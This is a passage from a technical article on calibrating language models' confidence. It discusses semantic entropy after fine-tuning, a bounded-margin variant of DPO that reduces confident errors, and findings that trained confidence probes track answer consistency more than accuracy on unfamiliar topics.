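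Krishnan and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy detected wrong answers before and after tuning. For Llama-2-7B on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, AUROC was 0.747 before tuning, 0.689 after standard SFT and 0.774 after tuning with the new loss. On TriviaQA, the new loss had only a very small advantage over SFT, with an AUROC of 0.842 compared with 0.837. The larger gain on CoQA is still useful evidence that fine-tuning needn't make entropy a worse guide to errors.

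For preference tuning, the authors of *The Alignment Paradox* limit the margin that standard DPO can keep widening. Their version replaces *β*Δ in the loss with

$$\min\bigl(\beta\Delta,\ M_{\max}\bigr),\qquad M_{\max} = 3.8\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{H_{\text{ref}}}{\ln|V|}\right)$$

where *H*_ref is the reference model's entropy for the prompt and |*V*| is the size of its vocabulary. Once *β*Δ reaches the limit, that pair stops contributing to the update. The limit is lower where the reference model is less certain.

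| Mistral-7B | Confident errors: standard DPO → bounded | ECE: standard DPO → bounded | Accuracy: standard DPO → bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1 | 1,630 → 1,591 | 0.282 → 0.279 | 47.6% → 47.6% |
| Epoch 8 | 2,409 → 1,559 | 0.391 → 0.332 | 43.8% → 47.6% |
| Epoch 10 | 2,137 → 1,480 | 0.410 → 0.363 | 42.9% → 47.6% |

At epoch 8, the bounded version made 35% fewer confident errors than standard DPO. Most of that difference comes from errors that standard DPO had added since the first epoch. The starting model already made 1,615 confident errors, and after one epoch, a more normal amount of training, the bound removed only 39.

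The bound didn't make the model well calibrated either. ECE was 0.332 at epoch 8 and kept rising while confident errors fell. Accuracy stayed at 47.6%, so the model's confidence must have moved further from its accuracy in ways the count of answers above 0.95 doesn't capture.

The limit is also very loose for short answers. With *β* = 0.1, *β*Δ reaches 3.8 only after training has multiplied the odds of the preferred answer by about 10¹⁶. Even at the lowest possible limit, 1.4, the factor is about a million. Huang and colleagues show that bounding *β*Δ limits the harm from prolonged DPO, but the bound can't ensure that a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

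### Trained confidence and consistent errors

Several of these methods work much better on the kind of questions used in training than on others. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) offer an explanation in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. A probe estimated each model's confidence from its internal state before it answered. Accuracy on a question was the probability that the original model assigned to the correct option, so a model that always chose the same wrong option had an accuracy of nearly zero.

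Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation between the probe's confidence and accuracy was 0.73 on topics held out from training. That looks like successful calibration, but Yax and colleagues also compared confidence with consistency, which they define as

$$1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

where *H* is the entropy over the *M* options. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it always picks the same option, right or wrong.

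For Qwen3.5-9B on medical topics absent from its training, confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model reliably chose one wrong option on many questions, which put its accuracy on them near zero, but the probe gave high confidence to many of these questions. The probe never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing. In arithmetic, where the held-out questions closely resembled the training questions, confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy.

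The same pattern appeared on other subjects. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence followed accuracy in arithmetic but consistency in science and medicine. The less similar a question was to the training data, the closer confidence was to consistency. During training, confidence began to follow consistency early and accuracy later.

A model can learn from checked answers that it often fails at a particular kind of problem, but this is of little use for judging its accuracy on unrelated subjects. The spread of its own probabilities is available for any question, and in a capable model a narrow spread usually goes with a correct answer. However, a false belief from pretraining can produce the same narrow spread as a true one, so a predictor that relies on the spread can't distinguish the two.

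Sharpening makes consistency a worse guide to accuracy. After three updates in the two-question example, the model gives the right answer a probability of 4% on question 1 and 97% on question 2. Its consistency is 0.73 on question 1 and 0.80 on question 2, so a predictor that based its confidence on consistency would be nearly as confident on the first question as on the second.

Yax and colleagues tested small models that answered without reasoning, so their result may not hold for larger models or for confidence stated after a chain of thought. But it fits RLCR's rise in ECE from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 elsewhere, and the uneven results of *Rewarding Doubt* on new tests. If the same mechanism explains those results, a developer would need checked answers from each field where the model will be used, because good calibration in one field wouldn't reveal the errors the model makes consistently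 in another.
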